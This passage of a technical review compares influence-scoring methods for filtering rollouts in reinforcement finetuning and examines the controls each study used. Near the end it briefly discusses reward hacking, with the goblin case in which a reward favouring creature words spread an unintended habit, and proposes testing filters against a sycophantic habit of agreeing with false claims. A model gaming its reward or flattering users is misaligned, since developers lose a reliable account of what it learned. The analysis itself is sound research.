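When Hu and colleagues inspected the lowest-scoring records in the FrozenLake navigation task, they found that many had advantages of the wrong sign, positive for moves away from the goal and negative for moves toward it. To check, they estimated the true advantages by averaging the returns of many rollouts from the same state and action. The recorded advantages often had the opposite sign from these estimates and differed from them by a large amount.

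If most advantages in a buffer have the right sign, a record with the wrong sign will tend to push against the average. Suppose three records push a single parameter by 1, 1 and $-1$. The average is $1/3$, so the third record has a negative score, and removing it raises the average to 1. But if the first two records had the wrong sign, filtering would remove the only correct one. Something like this may have happened in round 9 of the Highway driving task, where standard PPO's performance dipped and filtering made the result worse.

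A simpler filter, which removed records whose advantage differed in sign from the better estimate, did nearly as well as IIF in FrozenLake. In MiniGrid, a larger navigation task, this filter did worse than standard PPO, perhaps because the policy visited each state too rarely for the better estimates to be accurate. The gradient score is therefore more practical where true advantages are hard to estimate.

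### Two methods that use the average training gradient

*Understanding Data Influence in Reinforcement Finetuning* (Tan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces RFT-Inf, a method for selecting training examples that also relies on agreement with the average gradient. The paper defines an example's importance as how much removing it would change the final training reward. It approximates this change by working backward through optimization, using first-order approximations between adjacent steps. The resulting estimator compares the example's gradient with the average gradient direction of all the training examples.

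This derivation would naturally lead to a sum of alignments over the training steps, like TracIn's. The abstract doesn't state whether the final score keeps that sum or uses a single alignment, so RFT-Inf can't be counted as a test of TracIn's sum. RFT-Inf reports higher rewards and faster convergence, but it targets overall reward, not a particular behavior.

DIEM, a later method with the same lead author, uses one training step at a time. It was introduced in *Dynamic Important Example Mining for Reinforcement Finetuning* (Tan, Wu and colleagues, 2026). DIEM scores each sample by the dot product of its gradient with the current batch's total gradient, then reweights the samples to maximize the weighted sum of scores while keeping the length of the total gradient fixed. On a visual mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter model reached 58.0% with DIEM and 53.0% when random values replaced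 the scores.

This result is hard to interpret because the published formulas imply that DIEM should leave training unchanged. The weighted sum of scores is proportional to the dot product between the reweighted gradient and the original batch gradient. Among vectors of the same length, the original gradient itself gives the largest dot product, so equal weights are already optimal. The reported weights did change during training, so the implementation must differ from the formulas, and the 5-point gain can't be attributed to the score as defined.

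### Filtering toward reference answers

Shu and colleagues use the supervised loss on human-preferred solutions as their target, which comes from outside the buffer. Their algorithm, I-PPO, discards rollouts with negative scores and weights the rest in proportion to their scores. They tested it on five language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and on five datasets. In the main comparison, which covers three of those datasets and three measures of accuracy, I-PPO was significantly better in 36 of 45 settings. For example, 68.3% of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's responses on grade-school mathematics were correct with I-PPO, compared with 55.7% with PPO.

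The significance tests use standard errors from five runs of each trained model. These appear to be repeated evaluations, in which case they don't show how much the results would vary between training runs. I-PPO also uses information from human-written solutions, which an ordinary PPO update doesn't. The published ablations don't compare I-PPO with standard PPO plus a supervised loss on those solutions, which would show how much of the gain comes from the extra information.

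Discarding a random half of the rollouts gave lower accuracy than I-PPO on the 1-billion-parameter model. But the share of rollouts that I-PPO discards changes during training. In one run, positive scores greatly outnumbered negative ones during the first 100 steps, and negative ones were in the majority by steps 200 to 300. A closer control would randomly discard as many rollouts as I-PPO does at each step.

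*Influence-based Online Experience Selection for Effective RLHF* (Gong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to filtering for a specific behavior. Its method, InfOES, uses a return target on eight validation prompts, chosen to represent either harmlessness or helpfulness, and discards the lowest-scoring 15% of rollouts in each round. With PPO on a varied mix of prompts, InfOES raised a 7-billion-parameter model's harmlessness reward from 3.12 to 3.58 and its helpfulness reward from 2.54 to 2.79. It also improved average rewards with GRPO and another policy-gradient algorithm.

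The same general-purpose reward model supplies the feedback for both objectives, so the two targets differ mainly in their prompts. To test whether the scores are specific to a target, one could filter the same rollouts for each objective and check whether each filter helps its own objective more than the other. A general improvement in both would suggest that the filter mostly removes noisy rollouts.

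### Flawed reasoning behind correct answers

To examine what their filter removed, Shu and colleagues also used GPT-4o to classify the reasoning in every rollout with a correct final answer. A manual check of 100 rollouts matched 93% of its labels. The table gives the share of correct mathematics answers with any kind of flawed reasoning, then the share with a "reasoning shortcut", a flaw in which important steps are skipped.

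| Model | Any flaw, negative / positive score | Shortcuts, negative / positive score |
|---|---|---|
| Rho 1B | 41% / 22% | 30% / 19% |
| Gemma 2B | 32% / 17% | 28% / 15% |
| Qwen 3B | 27% / 14% | 26% / 13% |
| Phi 4B | 25% / 11% | 23% / 11% |
| Llama 8B | 29% / 12% | 27% / 11% |

Flawed reasoning was about twice as common among negative-scoring answers, although all these answers were correct. The scores therefore contain some information that correctness alone doesn't. Shu and colleagues suggest using the scores, which need no extra training, as a reward for good reasoning.

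Most of the difference comes from shortcuts, many of which are just brief. In one example, a shop has cats and dogs in the ratio 2:3 and 14 cats, and the response concludes that there are 21 dogs without showing the multiplication. The reasoning is correct but terse, so some of the pattern may reflect how closely a response's layout matches the worked solutions in the target. For every model except the smallest, answers reached by wrong or nonsensical steps made up less than 5% of the negative-scoring group.

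A negative score is also a poor way to identify flawed reasoning in a single rollout, since GPT-4o judged the reasoning sound in 59% to 75% of the correct answers with negative scores. The comparison pools every training step. If the models gave shorter answers late in training, when negative scores were more common, timing could explain part of the difference. Comparing rollouts of similar length from the same step would help separate these explanations.

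### What the high-scoring records have in common

Inspecting the highest-scoring records gives some of the best evidence that the scores can explain a particular action. In Highway, Hu and colleagues chose slowing down behind another car as the target and followed the top records through training. They found three phases:

1. Early on, the top records rewarded slowing down or penalized other actions, with little regard to the traffic situation.
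2. Later, the top records increasingly came from situations in which the car was close behind another vehicle.
3. Near the end, most scores were close to zero and dominated by noise, so the top records had no clear pattern beyond the link between action and advantage.

To measure the second phase, they connected records with similar situations in a graph and calculated how much the scores of connected records differed. With $w_{ij}$ as the similarity of two records and $\tilde S_i$ as a score divided by the largest in its round, this *roughness* is

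$$\frac{\sum_{i<j}w_{ij}(\tilde S_i-\tilde S_j)^2}{\sum_{i<j}w_{ij}}.$$

Roughness fell sharply in the second phase, meaning similar situations had begun to get similar scores. The same three phases appeared in Acrobot, where an agent swings a two-part arm upward.

Part of this result follows from how the score works. The dot product of two gradients depends on how similar the network's internal vectors are, and Hu and colleagues measured similarity with the internal vectors of a fully trained network. As the policy's vectors come to resemble those, scores should start to cluster. The phases still show when a reward in one situation began to affect the same action in similar situations. They also show that reading only the top records from a late round could be misleading, since there may be little left to explain by then.

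The pattern is plausible, but the removal experiments all used return as the target, so they support only the return scores. Hu and colleagues didn't remove the top records for slowing down and check whether the car then slowed down less often.

### Filtering over several rounds

Liu and colleagues built a filter called RINSE from the optimization-only version of RL-IF, which follows each record's effect through later updates. RINSE first trains normally for up to five rounds and scores all the records by their effect on the last policy's return. It then removes the records with the most negative effects and retrains from the start on the rest. On six control tasks, RINSE needed an average of 42.8% fewer rollouts than standard PPO to reach the same performance.

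RINSE also needed fewer rollouts than IIF on all six tasks. The difference was large on BipedalWalker, where RINSE used 47% as many rollouts as PPO and IIF used 75%, but small on LunarLander, where they used 50% and 53%. Because RINSE trains twice, it reduces training time less than it reduces the number of rollouts. It was slower than standard PPO on Ant and FrozenLake, and slower than IIF on LunarLander.

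In a detoxification test on the same 2.7-billion-parameter model that Hu and colleagues used, RINSE was more than three times as fast as standard PPO and more than twice as fast as IIF. These figures imply a much smaller speedup for IIF than the fourfold one in the original experiment. The two experiments used different training objectives and discarded different shares of the data, so the size of the benefit seems to depend heavily on the setup.

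RINSE's improvement over IIF is consistent with the finding that later updates change a record's effect. But RINSE also ends a window early if the average return falls, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of scoring over several rounds.

### Selecting prompts

Gradient alignment can also help choose prompts before training on them. CROPI, the method of Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, compares the gradient of expected reward on a training prompt with the corresponding gradient on a validation set. It estimates these gradients from responses collected in advance, so it doesn't need to sample new responses to every candidate prompt. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained 2.66 times as fast, measured in steps, when each stage used only the best 10% of the data. *GradAlign* selects problems in a similar way but with fresh rollouts. Both methods predict which prompts will help raise reward,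 but a prompt's score doesn't identify which training responses taught the model a habit.

### Which controls the studies included

The filtering studies all compare their methods with ordinary training. The table lists the other controls that help test whether the scores themselves caused the improvement.

| Study | Random control | Other controls |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues (IIF) | Similar number of records removed, in control tasks | Errors in the advantage; errors in the value estimates |
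| Shu and colleagues (I-PPO) | Half the rollouts removed, on the 1B model | A separate model that grades reasoning steps |
| Liu and colleagues (RINSE) | Same share of records removed | IIF |
| Gong and colleagues (InfOES) | Random selection | Perplexity, length, reward variance, match with learning progress |
| Tan and colleagues (DIEM) | Random values in place of scores | Success rate and estimated difficulty |

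None of these controls ranks rollouts by gradient size alone. The most negative scores tend to belong to rollouts with large gradients, and removing a few very large gradients could make training more stable whatever their direction. A suitable control would remove the same number of rollouts in each round, choosing those with the largest gradients. This is worth testing because a ranking by gradient size matched TracIn in Nautiyal's experiment with a planted word.

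A ranking by only the advantages used in training is also missing. It would require no gradients, and for I-PPO it would show whether the filter does more than favor responses that already had high advantages. The advantage-based filter that Hu and colleagues tried is a different control, because it needs a second, more accurate estimate of every advantage.

### Why a good filter may be a poor explanation

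To be useful, a filter only has to be right somewhat more often than it is wrong. Suppose 60 of 100 rollouts each raise the target by one unit and the other 40 each lower it by one, for a total increase of 20. If the scores have the right sign 70% of the time, removing the negative-scoring rollouts leaves 42 helpful and 12 harmful ones, and the total rises to 30. Removing 46 rollouts at random would instead lower the total to about 11. But 18 of the 46 rollouts the filter removed (39%) were helpful, and these would mislead someone who read the discarded rollouts to learn what had harmed the model.

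Liu and colleagues' results show a similar gap in practice. On HalfCheetah, TracIn's rank correlation with retraining was 0.138, yet IIF, which uses TracIn scores, needed 58% as many rollouts as standard PPO. Retraining noise probably lowered the correlation, and the two experiments used different training lengths. Even so, a large reduction in rollouts doesn't require an accurate ranking.

Most filters also use a single set of parameters, because they choose rollouts before the update. This is enough to predict roughly which rollouts will help, but it leaves out clipping and any change in a rollout's gradient during the round. Explaining a habit that developed over a long run also requires comparing rollouts from different rounds, which a filter never has to do.

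The difference in targets is probably the biggest obstacle. A filter for return also keeps rollouts that earn reward in an unintended way. In OpenAI's goblin case, the reward favored creature words, so the gradients of goblin rollouts would often have aligned with the average gradient, and those rollouts would have passed the filter. Filtering might have made the habit spread faster.

The single-round experiment of Hu and colleagues could test explanations directly if it used a different target. Researchers would score each rollout in a buffer for its influence on a habit, such as agreeing with false claims, then remove the highest-scoring rollouts and retrain from the same starting policy. If the scores identify the rollouts that strengthen the habit, it should increase less than it does after removing the same number of rollouts chosen at random, by advantage, or by gradient size. Other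 behaviors, such as response length and general politeness, should change much less.
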